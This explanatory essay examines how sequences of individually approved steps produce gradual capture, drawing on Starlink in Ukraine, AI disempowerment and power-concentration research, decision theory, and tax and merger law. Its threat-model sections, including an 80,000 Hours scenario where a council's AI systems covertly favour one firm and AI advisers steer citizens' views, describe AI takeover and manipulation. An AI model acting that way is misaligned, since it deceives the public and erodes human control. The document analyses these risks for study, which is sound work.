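# Trajectory-Level Evaluation of Gradual Capture: Judging a Sequence When Each Step Looks Acceptable

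## What gradual capture is and why the whole sequence matters

Gradual capture occurs when one actor's control, or dependence on that actor, grows over many steps until others can no longer effectively contest its position. Unlike a coup or a hostile takeover, it can pass review at every step. A regulator, board or parliament finds each proposal reasonable and approves it, and one party ends up with a position that nobody voted to give it.

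Ukraine's use of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is a small example of gradual capture. Starlink had given the country critical internet access since the Russian invasion of February 2022 (Fortune, 2023). For a country under attack, accepting each further terminal was an easy decision, but together those decisions left a foreign businessman able to switch off part of an army's communications. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Musk had done so in autumn 2022, telling a senior engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav, in the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian attempt at encirclement (Kyiv Independent, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and Musk had earlier written that the company would never do such a thing (USAfrica, 2025).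 A different episode, a refusal of coverage for an operation off Crimea, had already angered US senators. One of them, Jack Reed, objected that no private citizen can "have the last word" on national security (Fortune, 2023), an issue that no single order of terminals had raised.

A *step* is one decision or action that someone could approve or refuse on its own, such as one order of Starlink terminals. A *sequence* is a set of steps that an assessor judges together because of who takes them, what links them or what they change. The *trajectory* is how a measured state of affairs, such as the share of front-line communications that run over Starlink, changes over the sequence. *Per-step review* judges each step by the difference it makes to the situation just before it. That situation already includes the effects of every earlier step, so the hundredth order looks as small as the first. *Trajectory-level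 evaluation* judges steps by the change they make together, measured from a fixed *baseline*, which is the actual or hypothetical state of affairs with which the assessor compares the trajectory.

*Centralisation* is a rise in the share of decisions, resources or capabilities that one actor or a few hold. *Dependency* is reliance on a supplier, ruler or system that the reliant party can end only with great difficulty or after a long delay, and *exit time* is how long it would take to restore the function without that supplier, ruler or system. A process shows *path dependence* when earlier steps change which later steps are likely or feasible. *Lock-in* is a state that has become very hard or impossible to leave. By these definitions, Ukraine was dependent in 2022, probably seriously, but not captured. Ukrainian forces still retook Kherson later, and American legislators could still demand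 answers from the Pentagon.

### The threat model from AI research

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control to AI without a sudden seizure of power, which was the scenario in most earlier writing about AI catastrophe. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, buying, striking and suing. People also have implicit control because institutions depend on them: states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, firms need workers and customers with wages, and cultures need people to make and pass on ideas. Institutions therefore have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing, whatever their leaders would prefer. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions need people less. Explicit control then weakens too, because the people who vote and strike have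 less to withhold.

Competition makes it hard for organizations to avoid replacing people with AI. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates this with an invented manufacturer, Hammer Co., whose chief executive likes the staff and wants to keep them. A rival buys robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Customers want the cheaper hammers, so Hammer Co. must replace its workers or close. Armies face the same pressure, because waiting for human decisions makes them slower than an opponent that doesn't wait.

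Kulveit and colleagues trace the mechanism through the economy, culture and the state, and the links between these matter as much as the parts. Money that no longer depends on human workers can buy political influence. A state that draws its revenue from automated firms has less reason to protect its citizens' bargaining power. Culture, increasingly produced by AI systems, may make all this seem normal. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure even their basic needs. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice because most of the usual welfare measures would be rising. In the conference version (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, in *Position*), they stress that incremental improvements in AI are enough to start the process.

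This argument is about mechanisms, and no measured case of the full process supports it. It assumes that AI will come to outdo people at nearly all the work institutions need, and that explicit control cannot survive long without implicit control. To support the second assumption, Kulveit gave CBS News the comparison of oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most citizens for tax. Norway is an exception because it was a settled democracy before it found oil. Many countries will also be settled democracies when advanced AI arrives, so the comparison supports only a tendency. Critics such as Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, add that gradual scenarios leave out resistance.

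A year earlier, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had described another slow route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the decisive hypothesis, catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligent system that affects everything at once. On the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions, which spread through particular clusters of institutions, interact, and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The paper's analogy is greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but add up to a large effect.

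In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and routine breaches of rights have each done damage that a society could survive. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who already distrust official information riot, and governments busy with their own crises cannot coordinate a response. The path to this point includes partial recoveries, so a good year would not show that the danger had passed.

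The two accounts are often cited together but end differently. Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, while in that of Kulveit and colleagues it may run smoothly, even prosperously, with people no longer steering it. Only the second ending is close to capture, since a fragile society need not be under anyone's control. Kasirzadeh's explanation of why reviewers miss a build-up still applies to capture, because each risk framework covers its own domain and harms collect in the gaps between them. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that such accumulation is too complex to track by arguing that complexity is a reason to build monitors for thresholds and compounding effects, while granting that these need much more development. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but a monitor that can classify any set of small harms as a build-up will flag one everywhere, and a method for judging sequences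 has to guard against that error too.

Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, start with who ends up with the power, which neither of the previous accounts covers in much depth. Following Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Extreme concentration has three components. *Acquisition* means that AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power, for instance through better models, more chips, or AI combined with a security apparatus it already has. *Disempowerment* means that the actor uses this power to severely disempower most people, whether politically, economically, by force or by controlling what they know. *Entrenchment* means that the new order sustains itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. For example, a ruler might no longer need the loyalty of generals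 and officials, or a society might have no working alternative to the AI systems it runs on.

A large market share alone doesn't meet the definition, because all three components must be present. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Those figures are relevant to acquisition, but they don't show whether anyone has been disempowered or whether the position would survive a challenge. The components also don't have to occur in that order. Dependency can become difficult to reverse long before the supplier uses it against anybody, which is roughly what the Starlink reports describe. The definition covers some cases that aren't gradual, since acquisition can happen overnight through hacking or a government's seizure of a laboratory.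 It also leaves out some cases of gradual capture, which can take place within a single ministry or industry and leave most of the world unaffected.

### Planned, drifting and competitive sequences

In a planned sequence, one actor chooses the steps to reach a particular outcome. That actor can learn what reviewers let through, design each step to pass, and spread the steps over years, so a slow pace is not evidence that the sequence is innocent.

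No one plans a drifting sequence. People take each step because it is convenient, and the overall result is a by-product. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models one such case. When people work a problem out for themselves, they learn about their own situation and also add a little to what everyone knows. AI advice tailored to the situation replaces that effort. Each decision can improve while people stop renewing the shared knowledge, and if the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort readily enough, that knowledge can collapse in the model. This theoretical result depends on those conditions, but it shows that a trajectory can be harmful even when no single step is. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, argues similarly in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that each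 handover to AI may make sense, while thousands or millions of them leave no human really deciding anything.

In a competitive sequence, the actors may foresee the outcome and dislike it. They continue because they would lose their place if they stopped alone, as Hammer Co. would have lost its business. Someone who is drifting can stop once they learn where the steps lead, but a competitor also needs a rule that binds both it and its rival.

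Real sequences will often combine deliberate plotting, competition and drift. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional example involving a company called Apex AI. In 2029, competitive pressure in the form of fear of China leads the US government to put all American AI development under a single council. Apex obtains three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex 60% of the computing power for American AI, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is dropped. The council's AI systems have been subtly favouring Apex all along. Citizens have also drifted into asking AI advisers what to think about the merger, and the advisers favour it. An assessor who insisted on proof of a plot would miss most of this story,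 but assuming a plot whenever power accumulates would mean accusing many firms and officials who were only keeping up with their rivals.

### When concentration becomes capture

Concentration and reliance are not bad in themselves. Patients rely on surgeons, and parliaments let a few central bankers set interest rates. Satellite networks and chip factories cost so much to build that one large supplier can often serve everyone more cheaply than several small ones. Concentration may even reduce some dangers. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but acknowledges that a sole AI developer would feel less pressure to skimp on safety. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot use, does not treat deference to AI as inherently a problem.

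The risk of delegating decisions depends on what control people keep. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely hand over decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. It separates how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The public has little day-to-day influence over a central bank, for example, but the risk of permanent loss is low because a legislature can rewrite the bank's mandate.

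Legitimacy is related to capture but separate from it. On the ordinary democratic view, concentrated power is legitimate when the people subject to it granted it knowingly, through rules that the holder cannot rewrite alone, and can take it back. A firm that wins a contract by bribery holds its position illegitimately, but a court may end that position within months, so this is not capture. A government that wins a fair election and then lawfully changes the rules for its own removal, one clause at a time, is more worrying. Voters did give it a mandate, but they may no longer be able to withdraw it, even if each amendment was legal.

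The hardest cases to judge are those in which people keep the formal right to take power back but gradually lose the practical ability. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and that there may then be nobody who can fix the system when it fails. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, describe a subtler loss, which they call agenda control, in which people still make the final choice but AI systems determine which options reach them. In their model, a group is decisive if its agreement is enough to settle a choice, and minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Agency has eroded completely when a single minimal group is decisive for every choice. Almost no real case will meet that condition exactly. Kulveit and colleagues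 list distinguishing AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces them as an open research problem, and there is still no agreed way to draw the line.

### The questions an assessor has to answer

The order of the questions below matters because most of the answers depend on earlier ones. We can't measure change without a baseline, and if a large change turns out to be noise, we don't need plots or rivals to explain it.

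1. Which steps belong together, and from what baseline should the assessor measure them?
2. How far have control and dependency moved since then, and how long would exit take now?
3. Is the movement a sustained direction, or could ordinary variation have produced it?
4. Have earlier steps made later ones harder to refuse, or have they merely come first?
5. Is one actor planning the sequence, are rivals driving one another, or is nobody steering?
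6. Did the people subject to this power authorise it, and could they still withdraw it in practice?
7. Given those answers, should the next step go ahead, go ahead with conditions, or stop?

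## How approved steps add up to an outcome nobody approved

Per-step review can fail even when every reviewer is honest, attentive and right about the step they review. The baseline for comparison may shift, or a step may remove options that nobody counted. Many people may decide separately, each seeing only their own part. Comparisons that hold between neighbouring steps may not hold across the whole sequence. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies.

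### The reference point moves

Suppose a government department cuts its independent inspectorate every year for twenty years, each time removing 3% of the remaining inspection capacity. The finance ministry rejects only cuts above 5%, so all twenty pass. The share left after n cuts is 0.97 to the power n, so twenty cuts leave 54.4% of the original capacity and remove about 46%.

| Cut | Share of the remaining capacity that it removes | Share of the original capacity that it removes | Total loss since the start |
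|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 4th | 3% | 2.7% | 11.5% |
| 10th | 3% | 2.3% | 26.3% |
| 20th | 3% | 1.7% | 45.6% |

The ministry allows the decline because it applies its limit to a starting point that drops after every approval. If it had instead set a limit of 10% on the total loss since the first year, it would have refused the fourth cut. Compounding makes the total loss smaller, because each cut is a percentage of a shrinking base. Twenty cuts of 3% of the original capacity would have removed 60%. Staff turnover helps to hide the decline, because an official who arrives just before the twelfth cut has never worked with more than 72% of the original inspectorate.

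The ministry never decided to cut the inspectorate nearly in half, and under its 5% rule the question would never have come up. The 46% loss may still be justified, since the department may have had twice as many inspectors as it needed. Which starting point should be the baseline is a separate question.

### Steps close off options

Economists worked out the value of lost options while studying wilderness preservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land whose value in its natural state is uncertain and which nobody can restore after development. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

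Suppose an irreversible step brings an immediate gain of 2 and later either a gain of 10 or a loss of 10, with equal odds. The later gain and loss cancel on average, so the step is worth 2, and a reviewer who compares that with the 0 from refusing it for good will approve. But the reviewer could also wait until the later outcome is clear and take the step only if that outcome is a gain. Waiting gives up the immediate 2 but yields 10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5. Approving the step now is therefore worth 3 less on average than waiting, even though the reviewer correctly judged it better than permanent refusal.

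The OECD, which publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only if there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible and waiting offers a chance to learn. If the news in the example would not arrive in time, waiting would be worth 0 and the step should go ahead.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value from a similarly named measure, which is named after the economists Dixit and Pindyck. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has waited, which is 5 in the example. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net advantage of waiting, which is 3. To correct a step's score, an assessor should subtract the 5, which turns +2 into −3. Subtracting the 3 would give −1, which is the right verdict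 but the wrong margin. If the immediate payment were 4, the same confusion would let a bad step through, because the net advantage of waiting would be only 1, and 4 − 1 is positive.

Waiting also has drawbacks. If the immediate payment were more than 5, acting at once would be right. Ukraine's early orders of Starlink terminals probably met that condition, since an army without communications can't wait a year to learn how a supplier will behave.

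Unlike the decision about a single piece of wilderness, a sequence of steps can have later gains and losses that all depend on the same unknown, such as whether a supplier will stay trustworthy once its customers are unable to leave. Ten such steps, each equally likely to gain 12 or lose 8, total 120 if the supplier stays trustworthy and −80 if it doesn't. Ten unrelated steps have the same average total, 20, but their gains and losses mostly cancel out, and the chance of losing 80 is about one in a thousand instead of one in two. Each step looks the same on its own in both cases, so an assessor has to ask what the steps have in common before accepting their combined risk.

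### Many people decide separately

Better memory would solve the finance ministry's problem, but not the one the economist Alfred Kahn described in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), a hundred consumers each make a small choice, and together their choices produce a market change a hundred times as large. They might have voted against that change if asked. Consumers can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

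Suppose a hundred towns are customers of a small software supplier, and a dominant supplier offers each a better deal. A town gains 1 by moving, but each move also weakens the small supplier, which later worsens every town's terms by 0.03. Each town is therefore 0.97 better off moving than staying, so all hundred move. By the end, each has gained 1 and lost 3. Every town would have voted against this outcome, yet none made a mistake. Even if the last town knows the whole history and has already lost 2.97 through the others' moves, it is still 0.97 better off moving than holding out alone.

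The verdict reverses if each move sets every town back by only 0.005, because every town then ends up 0.5 better off and would have voted for the change. Kahn claimed only that the combined result of small choices need not match what people want. A hundred small choices in the same direction are not, by themselves, evidence that something has gone wrong.

Businesses usually make decisions by estimating in advance what a large number of customers will do in total over time. The dominant supplier in the example may therefore have a forecast of all hundred moves, while each town has only its own contract. This difference can arise without bad intent, but it means that the party with the best view of the trajectory is often the one that gains from it.

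Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* applies the argument to the choice between railways, cars and air travel. Its remedy is to offer people the large choice as a single package, which governments can do but markets rarely do. It acknowledges that special interests and lack of foresight often stop governments. The remedy is harder to apply when the government is itself the actor gaining control, because someone else (a court, an opposition party, a referendum campaign) then has to force a decision on the whole package.

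### Comparisons fail to chain

A single decision-maker with a good memory can still choose a series of steps that leads to an outcome they would reject. Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a person who wears a device that applies a constant electric current. In the version that Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), the wearer receives $100,000 each time they turn a dial to the next setting, and they can never turn it back. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each turn seems to bring in money for no added pain. But the top setting is agony, and anyone who reached it would give back all the money to return to zero.

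We normally expect someone who prefers B to A and C to B to prefer C to A. The self-torturer doesn't, and a reviewer may not either. Suppose each step brings a benefit of 1 and a harm of 2, but nobody can detect a harm smaller than 10. A reviewer who compares each step with the one before it sees a benefit of 1 and no detectable harm. Comparing the fifth step with the start, the same reviewer sees a benefit of 5 and a harm of 10. The reviewer therefore prefers each step to what came before it, but also prefers the start to step 5.

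In that example every step did more harm than good, and better instruments would have detected this. Some philosophers think the self-torturer's case is similar. If the total pain outweighs the total money, then the average turn of the dial must add more pain than the money makes up for, whatever it feels like. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whose argument Tenenbaum and Raffman examine, propose a trial period in which the wearer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one. The wearer might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. That difference is evidence of more pain, and a sensible wearer would take it into account.

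Tenenbaum and Raffman answer with the case of smoking. Assume that each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The fiftieth cigarette is then exactly as risky as the first, so better measurement would find no hidden difference between them. The total risk still grows with each step. If each step carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster passes 50% at the sixty-ninth step. If the smoker's preferences stay the same, standard decision theory seems to permit only always smoking or never smoking. Tenenbaum and Raffman find it implausible that someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits for their health must be irrational.

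Their own solution is that a pattern of action can be irrational even though no single action in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality". They describe writing a book as a vague project because no particular moment completes or ruins it. A writer who always reads one more newspaper article will never finish the book, even though no single article prevents it. Rationality requires the writer to do enough work over the whole period, but at any given moment it only permits working instead of reading another pleasant, harmless article. Similarly, the self-torturer's wish for a life fairly free of pain permits stopping at a given setting without proof that the next one would hurt, while the wish for money rules out stopping at zero.

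They also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets each earlier turn and has no reason to expect another. That person seems reasonable at every turn and still ends up in agony. An agency that opens a new file for each application and never looks at the previous ones puts itself in the same position, except that it could have kept the files together.

Philosophers disagree mainly about why the self-torturer should stop. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that vague projects give no reason to revise decision theory if they merely reproduce the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. On this view, the argument for revision fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, allows that every further turn may satisfy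 the self-torturer's preferences better than stopping would, but holds that some turns fail another condition that an action must meet before the self-torturer ought to take it. An assessor needs little more than a point that most of these views support, which is that refusing a step can be sound even if nobody can show that the step does any harm on its own.

Michael Bratman's solution is for the wearer to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that someone who planned to stop at setting 25 but stopped at 26, still in tolerable pain and $100,000 richer, did nothing irrational. White (2017) considers both approaches incomplete. Tenenbaum and Raffman's objection is convincing for a person who fully controls the dial. But a ministry's leaders and staff change between steps, and the people who want the next step are lobbying for it, so the ministry has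 less reason to trust itself to stop at 26 and more reason to write the limit down beforehand.

### Do people notice gradual change?

All these calculations apply to reviewers who pay perfect attention. The problem is worse if people also overlook slow change. The obvious study to cite is Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), but one of its two authors no longer stands by it.

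In the first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar containing about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve an estimate of the amount as accurate to within 10%. For half of them, the estimates stayed close to the truth for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round eleven. Approvers earned 4% of any estimate they accepted, but there was a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off. This imitated an auditor whose fees come from the client. In the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

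A second experiment, with 74 people, tested whether the approvers believed the estimates they approved. After twelve rounds of approving, they made their own estimates and earned money only if these were accurate. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23. Gino and Bazerman inferred that the slow rise had partly shifted people's sense of how much was in the jar. They suggested that one reason for the effect was that people judge new conduct against past conduct, which would be a psychological version of the finance ministry's moving reference point.

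Max Bazerman stated in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Francesca Gino report on the data behind their joint papers. According to his entries there, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's experiments, and he never had access to the raw data. One failed replication would not normally rule out an effect, but nobody has produced the data needed to check the published figures, so they should not count as evidence that reviewers accept slow deterioration more readily than sudden change.

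Other work deals with people's own misconduct. Big Think describes an experiment in which the reward for cheating rose over three rounds. About 60% of participants who had earlier chances to cheat for less cheated for the largest reward, $2.50 a problem, compared with about 30% of those who had no such chances. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) attributes this kind of escalation to moral disengagement, in which people talk themselves out of feeling that an act is wrong. If correct, this may help explain how an official drifts into abuse, but it doesn't show that a separate reviewer would fail to see it.

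Research on climate graphs is more informative about perception. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, published under a slightly different title in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025, Liu, Snell and colleagues first asked 799 Americans to read about a fictional town with a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. The researchers built the graphs in pairs so that both showed an equally strong trend. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the freezing record rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, while people who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. A later experiment with records from five real lakes found a similar gap, with averages of 7.8 and 6.7.

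The second experiment looked for a reason. The data changed at a steady rate, but 73% of the people who saw the freezing record and 56% of those who saw temperatures reported a point at which the pattern changed markedly. People who reported such a point also rated the impact of climate change higher. Liu and colleagues then ran a statistical model that searches for sudden changes, and its confidence in them was also higher for the freezing records. Temperatures vary so much from year to year that a slow rise is hard to see, whereas a long run of frozen winters followed by a run of open water looks like a sudden change.

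People noticed the gradual trend in these experiments. Their rating of 6.6 out of 10 was well above "not affected at all", and the groups differed by less than a point. The groups' ratings also differed in a control experiment that drew a trend line through the temperatures, so failure to spot the slope does not fully explain the lower ratings. The participants also saw eighty years of data in one sitting. A regulator who receives one figure a year has a harder task, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

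An assessor can use this result by asking the board a yes-or-no question, such as "Could we replace this supplier within three months?", which will probably get more attention than a gradually rising line. But the either-or display led most viewers to see a turning point that was not there. A board that sees the answer change from yes to no may look for the decision that caused it and blame whoever made it, even though twenty earlier decisions contributed just as much.

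### The case for small steps

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, gave the classic defence of small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that, in practice, competent officials compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, see what happens and adjust. Textbooks of the time told officials to rank their goals, list every possible policy, predict the consequences of each and choose the best. Lindblom thought that nobody could do this for a complicated problem, because people disagree about values and often discover what they are willing to trade only when they face a concrete choice. He also thought that theories were too weak to predict the effects of a large change.

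In Lindblom's account, small steps are a way to learn. Earlier steps show what similar ones are likely to do, and mistakes stay small enough to correct. He also relied on many groups keeping watch, so that if one agency neglects an interest, another agency or group will usually defend it. This is a serious challenge to judging whole sequences, because if he is right, an assessor who claims to know where twenty steps lead may be repeating the comprehensive planner's mistake. Refusing harmless steps because of such a forecast has drawbacks, including that nobody finds out if the forecast was wrong.

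The irreversible step that was worth 2 at once and 5 after a wait shows when the defence holds. Suppose people could undo the step. They would take the immediate 2, keep the 10 if things went well and back out if they went badly. With instant warning and no loss from backing out, acting at once is worth 2 plus half of 10, or 7, which beats waiting. In practice, some harm occurs before the warning arrives, and backing out brings some loss of its own. If these losses total L, acting at once is worth 7 − L/2, which beats waiting as long as L is below 4. When L reaches 10, people gain nothing by backing out, and the value is back to the original 2.

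Trying something may also be the only way to learn about it. Waiting is then worth 0, while taking a fraction s of the irreversible step, and the rest only if the trial goes well, is worth 5 − 3s. This is 4.7 for a tenth of the step and 2 for the whole step. A smaller trial is therefore better as long as people can still learn what they need to know from it, much as Lindblom argued.

The defence holds when feedback arrives before much damage is done and someone can still undo the steps without much difficulty. Gradual capture can undermine both conditions. A supplier with a tenth of the market has every reason to behave well, whatever it would do with nine-tenths. If trustworthy and untrustworthy suppliers would act alike until their customers were unable to leave, nineteen years of good behaviour before then are no evidence of which kind a supplier is. An assessor who began with a 10% suspicion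 that the supplier was untrustworthy should still have it.

The overall outcome can be hard to reverse even though each step remains reversible on its own. Any of the hundred towns may cancel its contract with the dominant supplier, but once the smaller supplier has closed, a town that cancels has no other supplier to switch to. Judging how hard the outcome is to reverse therefore requires knowing what it would take to restore an alternative, and no single town's file will contain that information.

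Lindblom admitted in 1959 that the method had no built-in way to protect every value that matters. Twenty years later, in a sequel, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, Lindblom argued that a quick succession of small changes can transform the status quo faster than an occasional large one. Lindblom meant this as advice to reformers, but a government that wants to weaken its courts can use it just as well. In that case, the method's reliance on many watchers becomes a weakness. If the early steps remove inspectors, judges or rival suppliers, fewer people are left to report that a later step has gone wrong, and even fewer can reverse it.

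## Deciding which steps to judge together and against what baseline

Before judging a sequence, an assessor has to decide which steps belong to it and what to compare the result with. Tax courts, competition authorities and environmental agencies have made both decisions for decades, often because people split large transactions or projects into smaller ones to avoid a rule. Their reasons for joining steps, or for refusing to, apply to gradual capture better than their rules do.

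### Joining steps that belong to one plan

US courts can treat several formally separate steps as a single transaction when calculating how much tax someone owes. This *step transaction doctrine* grew out of Supreme Court decisions in the 1930s. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from A to D and stops at B and C only because the detour changes the tax. A court may then ignore or rearrange the stops.

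Courts have three tests for deciding when to do this, and Golding & Golding's *Step Transaction Doctrine Explained* is a plain guide to them:

- Under the *binding-commitment test*, steps belong together if the taxpayer already had a duty to take the later ones when taking the first.
- Under the *end-result test*, they belong together if the taxpayer meant them from the start as parts of a route to one particular outcome.
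- Under the *mutual interdependence test*, they belong together if the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones.

A binding commitment is easy to verify, so taxpayers know in advance how that test will treat their steps. But they can avoid it by leaving the last step formally optional, and courts seldom use it. The end-result test also covers optional steps, if there is evidence of what the taxpayer intended. The interdependence test doesn't require that evidence, only a judgment about whether a step made sense by itself. Courts and the tax authority have also long considered how much time passed between steps, according to the law firm Wood LLP.

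In *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, a U.S. Tax Court case, landowners had sold three parcels to a conservation charity for less than market value and claimed the discount as a charitable gift. The tax authority argued that the three transfers were interdependent, which would have disqualified the landowners from the deductions. The court disagreed because the charity had no duty to buy all three parcels and could have exercised any of its three options to buy separately, depending on how much money Congress provided.

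Ukraine's orders of Starlink terminals would fail all three tests. No order obliged the army to place the next one, nobody has reported that anyone intended to create dependence, and every terminal was useful on its own. The tax tests were designed to catch steps with little purpose except to change the tax, whereas steps towards gradual capture usually have a real purpose, which is why reviewers approve them. Meeting one of these tests is therefore a strong reason to judge a sequence's steps together, but meeting none is only a weak reason to judge them separately.

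### Adding up a series of purchases

Competition authorities can quantify the problem with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), which measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. Under the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's *Merger assessment guidelines* (2025), a market above 2,000 is highly concentrated and a rise of more than 100 is significant, though neither figure is decisive.

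The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Department of Justice published joint Merger Guidelines in December 2023. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the market's HHI by more than 100 and either leaves that HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market.

A market of fifty firms, each with a 2% share, has an HHI of 200. If one firm buys the others one at a time, its first purchase raises the index by 8 (2 × 2 × 2), and each later purchase raises it by 8 more than the one before.

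| Purchase | Buyer's share afterwards | Rise in HHI from this purchase | Total rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4% | 8 | 8 |
| 5th | 12% | 40 | 120 |
| 13th | 28% | 104 | 728 |
| 14th | 30% | 112 | 840 |
| 15th | 32% | 120 | 960 |

The fifteenth purchase is the first to trigger the presumption, because it takes the buyer's share above 30%. By then the index has risen by 960 in total, to 1,160.

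Judging the purchases together would not have triggered the presumption any sooner. The total rise passes 100 at the fifth purchase, but grouping the purchases does not change the buyer's share. Grouping does change the possible remedy here. If an agency blocks only the fifteenth purchase, the buyer keeps 30% of the market, whereas a case against the whole series also challenges the first fourteen.

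Grouping also changes when the presumption is triggered, because a limit on the change per step lets a buyer gain more of the market before reaching it if each target is smaller. In a market of a hundred firms with 1% each, a buyer's fiftieth purchase raises the index by exactly 100, so it still doesn't trigger the presumption, although the buyer now has 51% of the market. Measured from the start, the series would have triggered it at the thirtieth purchase, when the buyer reached 31% and the total rise was 930.

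The Department of Justice's *Guideline 8*, from the same 2023 document, lets the agencies examine a whole series of acquisitions when a firm has followed a pattern or strategy of buying in the same or related lines of business. The justification comes from a 1949 congressional report, which said the law was meant "to permit intervention in a cumulative process" before any monopoly existed. The agencies look at documents about the firm's plans and at its past deals, including those that fell through and those in other markets.

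The FTC's lawsuit against US Anesthesia Partners provides examples of such documents. The commission alleges that the company and its private-equity backer consolidated three large Texas markets through thirteen acquisitions, and that prices rose after each one. Internal messages described the goal as buying practices with a high market share and gaining leverage over insurers.

The guideline remained in effect after a change of government. Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* reported, disapprovingly, that President Trump's FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, had confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines still applied. According to Chambers and Partners' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), they continue to shape reviews, including the closer attention to serial acquisitions. Firms can learn from the guidelines how the agencies intend to reason, but a court can reject that reasoning.

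A separate US rule, similar to the tax doctrine, lets the agencies disregard a transaction or device that firms used in order to avoid reporting a merger. In March 2026, senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested in a letter to Nvidia that the company might have done this with Groq, a maker of AI chips. Nvidia had licensed Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees instead of buying the company. The two apparently made no filing, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). Because the rule depends on purpose, it would not apply to a buyer whose deals were small for ordinary commercial reasons.

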